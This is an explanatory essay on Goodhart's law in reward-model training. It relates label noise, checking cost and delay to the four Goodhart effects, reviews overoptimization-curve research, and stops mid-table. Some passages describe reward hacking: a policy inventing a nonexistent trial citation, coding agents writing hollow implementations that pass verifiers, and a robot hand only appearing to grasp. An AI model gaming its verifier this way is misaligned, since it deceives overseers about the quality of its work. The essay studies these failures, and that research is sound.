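# Do noisy labels, costly checks and slow outcomes predict different Goodhart failures?

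## What makes a task verifiable, and what are the Goodhart effects?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone uses the measure as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed a version of it in a 1975 paper on monetary management. Machine learning researchers have since adopted it, because training a model consists largely of increasing some measure. How much harm optimizing a measure does depends partly on how well anyone can check the model's work. Checking a sudoku solution is trivial, but checking medical advice is hard for several reasons.

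One example is a model that advises on the long-term treatment of type 2 diabetes. It reads a patient's history and test results and writes a plan covering drugs, diet, a blood-sugar target and follow-up visits. The goal is the patient's health over the next ten or twenty years. Doctors disagree about such plans, judging one carefully takes a specialist's time, and the complications a good plan prevents, such as kidney disease and loss of sight, can take years to appear.

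### Training against a proxy

Developers can't train a model on a patient's health twenty years from now, so they use a proxy reward, which is the score that training or selection maximizes in place of the true goal. Here it might be a physician's rating of the plan, or the share of checklist items the plan meets. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an answer, such as a program, a test suite, another model or a person. Physicians can't rate millions of plans, so developers often collect a limited number of judgments and train a reward model to predict them.

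An experiment on Goodhart's law also needs a gold reward, a score that the experimenter treats as the true goal and does not train on. This score can differ from the real goal. For example, a panel of specialists could supply the gold reward for diabetes plans and still be wrong about what keeps patients well.

The model being trained is called the policy. We can picture it as a distribution over answers, because for a given patient it would write some plans often and others almost never. The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n, in which the developer draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by making high-scoring answers more likely after each round of scoring. KL divergence, measured in nats, is how far the optimized policy has moved from where it started, and it is zero if nothing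 has changed.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts the two main forms of reinforcement learning on language models. With human feedback, the difficulty is statistical, because the developer has to estimate a reward from preferences that are noisy and differ from person to person. With verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker scores each answer, often as 0 or 1, and the main difficulty is finding the rare answers that pass. Diabetes advice mostly falls under human feedback, though a program could check parts of it, such as whether a dose is within the permitted range.

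Proxy reward equals an answer's true value plus an error. Among ordinary answers the errors may be small, and then proxy and goal rise together. But choosing the answers with the highest proxy reward favors large errors as well as high true values, and a wider search finds more large errors, so optimization makes the proxy less reliable. If proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward stalls or falls, the policy is overoptimized. Experimenters plot this as a curve against KL divergence.

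*Grounded Scaling* (2026) bounds how much a verifier can overstate the average reward. If the KL divergence between the verifier's distribution of outcomes and the true distribution is at most ε, and the reward never exceeds C in absolute value, then the average reward under the verifier can exceed the true average by at most C√(2ε). With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, the overstatement is at most 0.2. The bound is reassuring only while ε stays small. Estimates of ε are based on the policy's current answers, so they may no longer hold once optimization changes those answers.

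### Three measures of verifiability

Label noise is random error in individual judgments. Researchers usually estimate it from how much raters disagree. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance by dividing the raters' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

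In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked language models' answers to medical study questions as correct or incorrect, with the option to abstain. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612, which is usually described as between moderate and substantial agreement. Physicians would probably agree less about treatment advice for a particular patient, because they would not have a reference answer as they did in this study.

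Kappa needs careful reading because it depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of records from patients with a blood cancer, experts agreed 74.6% of the time on one set of questions, with a kappa of 0.60, and 75.0% of the time on another, with a kappa of 0.34. In the records behind the lower kappa, 72.5% of the answers to these questions were "False", so chance alone would have produced much of the agreement. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) has a more extreme case, a kappa of −0.01 on a score where 97% of the ratings were identical. Studies also differ over what counts as agreement. In *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), five raters ranked answers on home health management, and two raters counted as agreeing if their ranks were no more than one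 place apart. Under that rule, kappa for chronic disease risk assessment ranged from 0.663 to 0.839, depending on the pair of raters.

There is a deeper problem, which is that much disagreement is not error at all. When the myeloma experts disagreed and the case went to adjudication, 39.2% of the disagreements turned out to be between equivalent answers, and another 36.4% made no clinical difference. Only 8.4% were clinically significant. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a way to sort the remainder. He defines a task's reliability ceiling R* as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input settles, and splits the rest in two:

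1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

The resolvable part of the gap, δ_r, would vanish if the model had more information, but the subjective part, δ_u, would remain because the right answer depends on preferences with no fixed value. Majumdar classes medical diagnosis as having only a resolvable gap and open-ended advice as having a subjective one. A diabetes plan plausibly has both. Two specialists may differ because the file lacks a kidney test, or because they guess differently about how much the patient minds injections. Asking more raters will average out individual mistakes, but it will not supply the kidney test. A raw disagreement rate therefore tends to overstate label noise in the strict sense.

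Checking cost is the time or money needed to judge one answer properly. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison between pieces of work. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, while a faster, cheaper automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The five-point gap looks small relative to the saving, but it was measured before any policy had been trained against the grader, and the comparison doesn't show how the gap would grow afterwards.

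This definition depends heavily on what "properly" means. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) employed 141 physicians to build 2,500 medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. Once that work is done, a model can grade any answer quickly. But when other physicians answered a sample of these cases, they met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. Either those physicians gave mediocre advice, or the criteria include a good deal that a competent answer can leave out. In the second case, a quick check against the criteria would measure something other than the quality of the advice, and the true checking cost would be what a specialist needs to judge that quality.

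Another measure is the cost of checking an answer relative to the cost of producing it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar comparison between a cost curve for automating tasks and one for verifying the outcomes. For training, the relative cost is probably more informative than the absolute cost, since a policy can write thousands of diabetes plans in the time a specialist takes to read one.

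Resolution delay is the time between giving an answer and learning the outcome that shows whether it was good. A task can have more than one delay. In diabetes treatment, for example, the standard blood test reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months, while kidney damage may take ten years to appear. A developer who trains on the blood test shortens the delay by choosing a different proxy. Delay is separate from cost, since looking up a patient in a death register is cheap even after a fifteen-year wait.

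All three measures describe the task and how it is judged, but not how a particular verifier goes wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures that directly, in an artificial setting where an exact checker is available for comparison. Its main statistic is selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two answers. A verifier that checked only final outcomes had a selection error of 50.4%, no better than chance.

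### Verifier's law

The best-known account of verifiability is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025). It proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and lists five properties that make a task verifiable. These properties partly overlap with the three measures.

| Wei's property | Nearest measure | Where the two part |
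|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good | Label noise | Raters may differ over preferences without either making an error |
| Fast to verify: a few seconds per solution | Checking cost and resolution delay | Wei's property combines labor with waiting |
| Scalable to verify: many solutions at once | Checking cost | A price per answer hides whether checks can run in parallel |
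| Low noise: the check correlates tightly with quality | Label noise, in part | Raters can agree and all be wrong |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | None | A pass-or-fail verdict can be accurate and still rank nothing |

Wei argues that the law holds because these properties maximize learning. They let the developer take many training steps, each with plenty of signal. His example of slow verification is a novel diet, which is easy to propose but takes years to test. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy gives a shorter list with the same aim. He considers a task suitable for training if the model can start over, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each.

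Neither list is a theory of failure. Trainability and safety are, if anything, in tension, because fast and scalable checks let a developer optimize hard, and hard optimization finds the flaws in a check. A task can be quick to check at scale and still have a verifier with a systematic error, meaning a mistake that recurs on every answer with a certain property. The policy will then learn the mistake quickly. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating "hard to verify" as one natural kind, and compares this to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. In a comment on the post, a reader expects AI to automate tasks whose only difficulty is the resources needed to verify them much sooner than the others. That is also a forecast about progress. A separate literature covers how training goes wrong.

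### The four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant. It defines a "Goodhart effect" as any case in which optimization collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and it distinguishes four kinds.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so the true gain falls short of the measured one. This can be modelled as M = G + noise, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and the noise is normally distributed. Suppose the quality of diabetes plans is also normally distributed, with the same spread as the raters' noise and independent of it. A plan that scores two points above average is then expected to be only one point better than average. Choosing the plan with the higher score is still sound, because higher-scoring plans are better on average,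 but this depends on the model's assumptions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and concludes that both the tail of the proxy's distribution and the dependence between goal and error can matter greatly.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes answers into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to it: the proxy may be a simplification that was accurate enough only for ordinary cases, or the world may behave differently past some threshold. A reward model that has learned to prefer plans with lower blood sugar will serve most patients well until the target is so low that patients start to faint. The checklist of Zheng and colleagues illustrates the other route. Three quarters of the physicians' answers met 14 criteria or fewer, while a policy rewarded for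 each criterion is pushed toward meeting 30, where there are few if any physicians' answers to show whether more coverage still means better advice. Verifiers can also become less accurate when the inputs change. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges, reports one whose kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on medical concepts in their original form and 0.24 on altered versions. No policy had optimized those alterations, so the result is only weak evidence of what training could do.

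Causal Goodhart concerns proxies that correlate with the goal without causing it. Careful doctors may tend to cite guidelines, so citations would correlate with quality in a collection of human-written treatment plans. Rewarding citations trains the policy to add them without changing the treatment, so the correlation no longer holds.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different goal manipulates or exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the agent already had its own goal and "cobra effects", where the incentive itself gives the agent a reason to game the metric. The name comes from a story, perhaps a legend, that a bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Training on a proxy reward resembles the cobra case. If the verifier never looks up trials, a diabetes model might learn to cite a nonexistent trial to support its plan.

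This last category is the least clearly defined. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of the scheme, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and, more tentatively, that its definition refers to agents while the others are statistical. Manheim and Garrabrant write that an adversary works by creating extremal or causal effects, or by worsening regressional ones. An invented trial can then be classed as adversarial because of what the policy gains by it, or as causal because of how the citation relates to good treatment. Anyone predicting "adversarial failure" has to decide beforehand what will count.

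### The hypothesis

The three measures and the four effects suggest a mapping:

1. Disagreement between raters forecasts regressional Goodhart, because scatter in the ratings looks like the noise term in M = G + noise.
2. Checking cost forecasts adversarial Goodhart, because expensive checks leave most answers to a cheap verifier or to none, and a policy rewarded for passing can find what the cheap verifier misses.
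3. Resolution delay forecasts extremal Goodhart, because the developer must rely on a proxy fitted to old answers, and the policy can move far from those before any outcome arrives to correct it.

Nobody appears to have published these pairings as a set. They combine Wei's work on what makes answers checkable with Manheim and Garrabrant's on how proxies break, and neither source connects the two. The mapping is therefore a hypothesis. If it held, a developer could look at a task before training and know which failure to guard against.

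The scheme assigns no measure to causal Goodhart. This omission matters because a policy in training is always acting on the features of its own text, which is when causal errors arise. Agreement, cost and delay do not show whether citations make a plan better or only accompany better plans. Finding out would require adding or removing the citations and judging the treatment again.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) suggests that the effects tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power: regressional, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. If this is right, the failure a developer sees may depend mostly on how strongly training optimizes, whatever the task. A fair test of whether the task predicts the failure therefore has to compare tasks at the same level of optimization.

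A test of the hypothesis also needs tasks that are hard in only one way. Diabetes advice is hard in all three, so the hypothesis predicts all three failures for it, and no result could show which difficulty leads to which failure. Jokes would be better for testing disagreement, because people differ over them but can read one in seconds and have no later outcome to wait for. A long mathematical proof in ordinary prose takes a lot of work to check, but experts usually agree once they have done it. A forecast about next year's election can't be scored until the votes are in, but scoring it then takes little work and causes little dispute.

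## Can the Goodhart effects be told apart on an overoptimization curve?

To test the mapping, an experimenter needs tasks that are hard in only one way and a way to recognize which failure has occurred. The overoptimization curve, which plots gold reward against KL divergence, is the natural place to look. If each Goodhart effect changed the curve's shape differently, a developer could train a model on jokes or election forecasts and identify the type of failure from the plot.

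### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first extensive measurements of such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the gold reward. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

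The gold model always marked the answer with the higher gold reward as the better one, so the labels contained no random error. Any error in the proxies therefore came from their limited size and training data, not from disagreement between raters.

Gao and colleagues optimized a policy from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Write d for the square root of KL divergence and R for the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

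Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers found both formulas by trying different ones. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, but it also correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

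With α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the gold reward for best-of-n is d − 0.2d². It peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 draws. At 60,000 draws the gain is still 1.16. It would return to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws. The decline is slow because each extra nat requires nearly three times as many draws.

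With the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which for α = 1 and β = 0.2 is about 55, or a KL divergence of nearly 3,000 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold reward, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A comparison between a task with noisy labels and one with slow outcomes therefore has to use the same method for both, as well as the same KL divergence.

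### Reading the coefficients

Gao and colleagues interpret α and β using Manheim and Garrabrant's four effects. They observe that proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d. With independent normal noise alone, gold reward would rise by a fixed fraction of the proxy's gain and never fall. They therefore treat the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the regressional effect.

Suppose proxy reward in the example rises by 1.3 for each unit of d. At the peak, the proxy has gained 3.25 and gold reward has gained 1.25, so the gap is 2. On their reading, 0.75 of this gap is regressional, because the initial slopes differ by 0.3 and the peak is at d = 2.5. The remaining 1.25 comes from the β term.

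They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping. They also found that β shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger, which they interpret as larger reward models being more robust.

Gao and colleagues also use answer length as their example of causal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a policy could add length without adding information, which would raise proxy reward but not gold reward. They expect this to look like regressional Goodhart on their curves, so the quantity they call regressional may include causal effects too.

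Gao et al. expect no adversarial effects because they think their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy. One of their results fits this view. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. If larger policies were better at exploiting the proxy, the gap should have been wider for the larger one. But they tested only two sizes, and warn that their formulas may break down for more capable models.

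Best-of-n provides a stronger argument that a peak and decline can occur without an adversary. The policy never changes under best-of-n, so it can't have learned to exploit anything, yet gold reward still peaks and falls. This shape doesn't rule out an adversary, because an adversary could produce it too.

Reading α as a measure of regressional Goodhart has two technical problems. It relies on the slope of proxy reward, but Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted proxy reward well. And in the formula for reinforcement learning, the division between α and β depends on the unit of KL divergence. Using bits instead of nats raises α/β by about 0.18 with no change in the experiment, so α can't be a clean measure of one kind of failure.

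### Independent errors can cause a decline

Gao and colleagues write that gold reward declines either because their assumptions about noise are wrong or because some other Goodhart effect is at work. They favor the second explanation. Separate theoretical work shows how much the first can explain.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also assume that the proxy's error is independent of the goal, but they consider other error distributions besides the normal one. They keep only the options with the highest proxy scores and study how the average value of the goal changes as selection becomes stricter. The change depends on the error's distribution, especially its tail, which is how often very large errors occur.

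| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Average goal under stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Rises steadily |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to its starting level |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Log-normal | Rises, falls and rises again, according to numerical estimates |
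| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | Turns down only under very strict selection |

Under a power law, enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution, and they explain the decline. Among the options that clear a high bar, the worse ones needed a larger error to do so. Power-law errors that have to be large tend to exceed the required size by an amount proportional to it, so the worse options tend to overshoot by more and end up with the highest scores. When the bar is extremely high, every option needs a huge error to clear it, so small differences in the goal hardly matter and the average returns to its starting level.

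The relationship between proxy and goal stays the same throughout this process because every option's error comes from the same distribution, regardless of the option's quality or how strict the selection is. This is regressional Goodhart by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, but it produces the peak and decline that Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends this kind of result to training that limits KL divergence. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of proxy reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy could make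 a similar gain with a divergence of about 0.0024 nats by giving answers with errors above 100,000 once in every 10,000 attempts.

Continuing in this way, a policy can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while its answers are on average no better than before. On a plot, proxy reward would rise steeply near the vertical axis and gold reward would stay flat. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and the true value has no maximum, loosening the limit on KL divergence lets the true value grow without bound.

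They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with extremely high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 and added about 13 nats of KL divergence. These results suggest light tails, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

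If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of the quality of the answer, those errors can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on quality. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors and that the open ones do not.

### Errors that depend on quality

Showing that error depends on quality isn't enough to show that the failure is extremal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one point of the average. Raters could produce something like this if they agreed about excellent and terrible diabetes plans but disagreed about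 mediocre ones.

Working through the example gives a curve with a peak. If only answers scoring above 1 are kept, their average true quality is about 0.74. Raising the bar to 4 lowers the average to about 0.32, because nearly all the answers that score so highly are mediocre ones with lucky noise. Kwa and colleagues state that the average tends to 0 as the bar rises further, but it tends to 1, because the best mediocre answers need the least luck to pass. Their main point still holds. Light-tailed noise that favors no level of quality can stop true quality from growing as the bar rises, and can make it fall for a while.

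*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* analyzes two other kinds of dependence. If goal and error are jointly normal, the expected goal changes in proportion to the proxy, whatever the correlation between goal and error. This kind of dependence can change the slope of the gold curve, but the curve stays straight. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising, even though its correlation with the proxy among top-scoring options falls to zero. The paper calls this case "benign", and it shows that a vanishing correlation isn't enough to establish harm.

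In the other case, the goal has an exponential distribution and large errors are more likely when the goal is low. Optimization then drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter tail makes this happen faster, although heavier tails were the danger when the error was independent of the goal.

### A decline from geometry alone

Optimizing a proxy can lower the true reward even when the proxy has no noise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies small decision problems in which both the proxy and the true reward are fixed functions. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a shape with flat sides, and the proxy and true reward each rise at a constant rate in some fixed direction across it.

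Their explanation works in two dimensions. Suppose a diabetes policy sets an amount of effective treatment, x, and an amount of needless testing, y, each between 0 and 1. The proxy is 2x + y, and the true value is 2x − y because the tests burden the patient. If x and y both start at zero, the proxy rises fastest when x increases twice as fast as y. When x reaches its maximum of 1, y is 0.5 and the true value is 1.5. From then on, the policy can increase the proxy only by ordering more tests, which raises the proxy from 2.5 to 3 but lowers the true value from 1.5 to 1.

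In this example, neither formula changes or contains random error. The decline begins because the policy has used up the best way of raising its score and has to use another. Karwowski and colleagues show that this becomes more likely as optimization continues, and less likely when the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions.

In their experiments, which covered grids, trees and randomly generated problems, true reward peaked and then declined in 19.3% of cases. The researchers constructed the rewards at random, and even the largest problems were tiny compared with language models, so this figure is not an estimate for those models. The result shows that true reward can decline without a learned reward model, and so without one scoring unfamiliar answers.

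The needless tests are hard to classify, and the curve looks the same whether they are causal or extremal Goodhart. They could be causal if good doctors order more tests but the tests don't help. They could also be extremal, since the proxy and the true value rise together until treatment reaches its limit and then move in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues count proxies that ignore relevant features as extremal Goodhart, which would favor that label.

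### What the curve determines

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a simplification that makes it possible to say exactly what a best-of-n curve contains. Rank all the answers by proxy reward, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let g(u) be the average gold reward of answers at that position. The expected gold reward after n draws is then

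∫₀¹ g(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

A verifier's errors affect this curve only through g. For example, one verifier of diabetes plans might make heavy-tailed random errors, while another systematically favors dangerously low blood-sugar targets. If the average benefit to patients at each rank is the same for both verifiers, they produce the same curve for every n. The full curve is enough to recover g, but even unlimited data on the curve would not be enough to tell which verifier produced it.

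Khalaf and colleagues derive the rise and fall from this setting without assuming any particular Goodhart effect. Their theorem, that gold reward changes direction at most once, is too broad as worded. It holds if g itself changes direction at most once. But if g(u) = u − 2u² + 1.125u³, gold reward rises from one draw to two, falls until about seven draws, and then climbs past its earlier peak. So a developer who sees gold reward start to fall can't be sure that it will keep falling.

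A curve can still rule out some explanations. Any decline rules out independent normal noise, as Gao and colleagues point out. A decline below the starting level rules out all independent noise, including heavy-tailed noise. When errors are independent of quality, a better answer needs less luck to reach a given score, so selecting high scores can't make the average answer worse than it was at the start.

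This second test is hard to apply. In the earlier best-of-n example, gold reward would fall below its starting level only after 200 billion draws. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point, but it may also damage the policy for reasons unrelated to the verifier's errors. Even a clear result would show only that the errors depend on quality, which is compatible with extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart.

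### Later curves

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same shape in training without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Their policies had 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters and summarized online posts. Instead of using a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to one written by a person.

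This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Policies with a loose limit on KL divergence often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning fit the results well, but the quadratic in d that they had used for best-of-n fit about equally well. A good fit to either formula is therefore weak evidence about the process behind the curve.

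Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether answer length played a role. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent the decline, and may have worsened it, so length can't have been the whole explanation. Smaller policies relied on length more than larger ones, which suggests that models with less capacity rely more on simple features.

Two studies from 2026 show quite different shapes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with newer and larger models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion, and the largest training set contained 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

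√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in their results.

According to this formula, gold reward rises with optimization until K reaches about log M, and then stops rising. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6, so the ceiling would come at roughly 12.6 nats, ignoring constants. Ten times as much data would raise this by only 2.3 nats. Gold reward stops rising because a finite set of comparisons contains limited information about which answers are best, and by that point optimization has used it up.

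It is unclear which of the four effects this ceiling belongs to. It exists even when every label is correct, so noisy raters don't cause it, and it can occur without a change in the proxy's relationship to the goal. In their theory, random label errors don't change the upper limit on the gain, and the same formula fitted their experiments with noisy labels. The formula describes how much gain a given amount of data can support, so it doesn't rule out a decline for a policy that optimizes past the ceiling.

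In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models trained for legal reasoning, gold reward stayed near zero throughout training while proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers. In the second half of training, gold reward averaged 0.03 and proxy reward averaged 1.02. The proxy rewarded surface features of the answers, and training pushed each feature in the intended direction until the answers reached the length limit.

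Under Gao and colleagues' interpretation, a flat gold curve would mean that α and β are both close to zero and that the failure is regressional or causal. A causal explanation seems more natural, since adding the surface features of good legal writing needn't improve the reasoning. But the paper's subtitle calls the behavior "strategic abstention", which sounds more like adversarial Goodhart. Deciding between these explanations requires reading what the model wrote.

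### Overlapping categories

The effects are hard to tell apart partly because papers define them differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that weakens under optimization, and extremal Goodhart as the point past which more optimization makes the true outcome worse. Both definitions describe the curve's shape, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant define the effects by their causes. The power-law errors of El-Mhamdi and Hoang are regressional by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, but by the 2026 paper's definition they become extremal once the true outcome starts to worsen.

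Defining the effects by the shape of the curve makes them easy to identify, but it also makes part of the mapping trivial. If every decline counts as extremal, the hypothesis that resolution delay predicts extremal Goodhart means only that delay predicts a decline. It no longer involves proxies failing on unfamiliar answers, which was the reason for pairing the two.

The paper's examples also overlap. It uses tests that pass without checking anything to illustrate extremal Goodhart, and very similar tests to illustrate causal Goodhart. Its extremal cases include 2,243 runs in which coding agents wrote hollow implementations that satisfied the verifier. Someone focused on what the agent gains from passing could classify the same runs as adversarial. Gao and colleagues' example of answer length can also be classified in more than one way. In both papers, the label depends on which part of the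 example one emphasizes.

One way to avoid the ambiguity is to change a single feature and measure how the reward changes. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this for answer length in a simulation. A hidden variable, user engagement, makes answers both longer and better, but length has no effect of its own on users' preferences. A standard reward model trained on length and an imperfect measure of content learns to reward length. Lengthening an answer while holding its content fixed then increases the reward by the added length times the learned weight on length. When the researchers trained another reward model that removed the parts of the content measure and the preferences that length could predict, the weight on length was close to zero.

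This experiment identifies a causal error without an optimization curve. That was easier than on a real task because the simulation's designers knew that length had no effect. A real developer would need people to judge the lengthened answers again. An experimenter could test the mapping in the same way, by changing only one of disagreement, checking cost or delay within a single task.

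## Does disagreement between raters forecast regressional drift?

Disagreement is the easiest of the three difficulties to change on its own. An experimenter can flip some labels at random, keep everything else the same, and measure the effect on gold reward. If the mapping is right, noisier labels should flatten the gold curve without making it turn down. For one simple kind of selection, the mathematics supports this prediction exactly.

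### How agreement determines the slope

Suppose a specialist scores several treatment plans for one diabetes patient. Each score is X + Z, where X is the plan's true quality and Z is the specialist's random error. If X and Z are normally distributed and independent, the expected quality of a plan with a score of s is

E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it also holds approximately when the error isn't normally distributed but stays within a narrow range. The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Each extra point of score comes with that fraction of a point in quality, however high the scores go.

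Now suppose another specialist scores the same plans, with independent errors of the same size. The two sets of scores have only X in common, so their covariance is Var(X), and each has a variance of Var(X) + Var(Z). The correlation between the two specialists is therefore

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

which is the same fraction. A developer could measure the correlation between two raters and know the slope in advance, without ever observing true quality.

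A correlation of 0.5 matches the earlier case where quality and noise had the same spread, so half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. If both have a variance of 1, choosing the best of eight plans raises the score by about 2 points and quality by about 1.

Averaging several raters' scores raises the slope. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists developed for test scores, gives the reliability of an average of k raters as

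kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between two raters, and reliability is the correlation between the averages of two such panels. For five raters with r = 0.5, reliability is 2.5/3, or 0.83, so a gain of 2 points in the average score now means a gain of 1.67 points in quality. A gain of 2 points is harder to reach, though, because averages vary less than individual scores. It takes the best of about 18 plans instead of eight. With eight plans, the average score rises by 1.56 and quality by 1.30, so using five raters instead of one increases the true gain by about 30%.

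Raters often compare two answers instead of scoring each one. If quality and errors are normally distributed, two raters whose scores would have a correlation of r will prefer the same answer with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is two thirds when r is 0.5. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human raters at 60% to 75%. This corresponds to correlations between 0.31 and 0.71, so roughly 30% to 70% of a measured gain would be real.

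The correlation has to be measured among plans for the same patient, because best-of-n chooses between those plans. Some patients are easy to treat, and nearly any plan for them will score well. If such differences between patients add a variance of 3 to the example, the correlation across all plans is 0.8, but the slope among plans for one patient is still 0.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit of 5,000 prompts in which a model judge's overall correlation with the labels badly overstated its value for choosing among four answers to the same prompt.

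### Errors that raters share

In the formula, everything raters agree on counts as quality. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to only appear to grasp a ball. Raters watching the same footage would probably have agreed it had succeeded. Similarly, specialists who trained under the same guidelines might all overrate plans that lower blood sugar aggressively.

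The table below shows how a shared error affects the earlier example. Quality and each rater's total error both have a variance of 1. In the right-hand columns, half of the error variance is common to all raters. The gains are for choosing the best of eight plans.

| Raters averaged | Reliability, independent errors | True gain, independent errors | Reliability, half-shared errors | True gain, half-shared errors |
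|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
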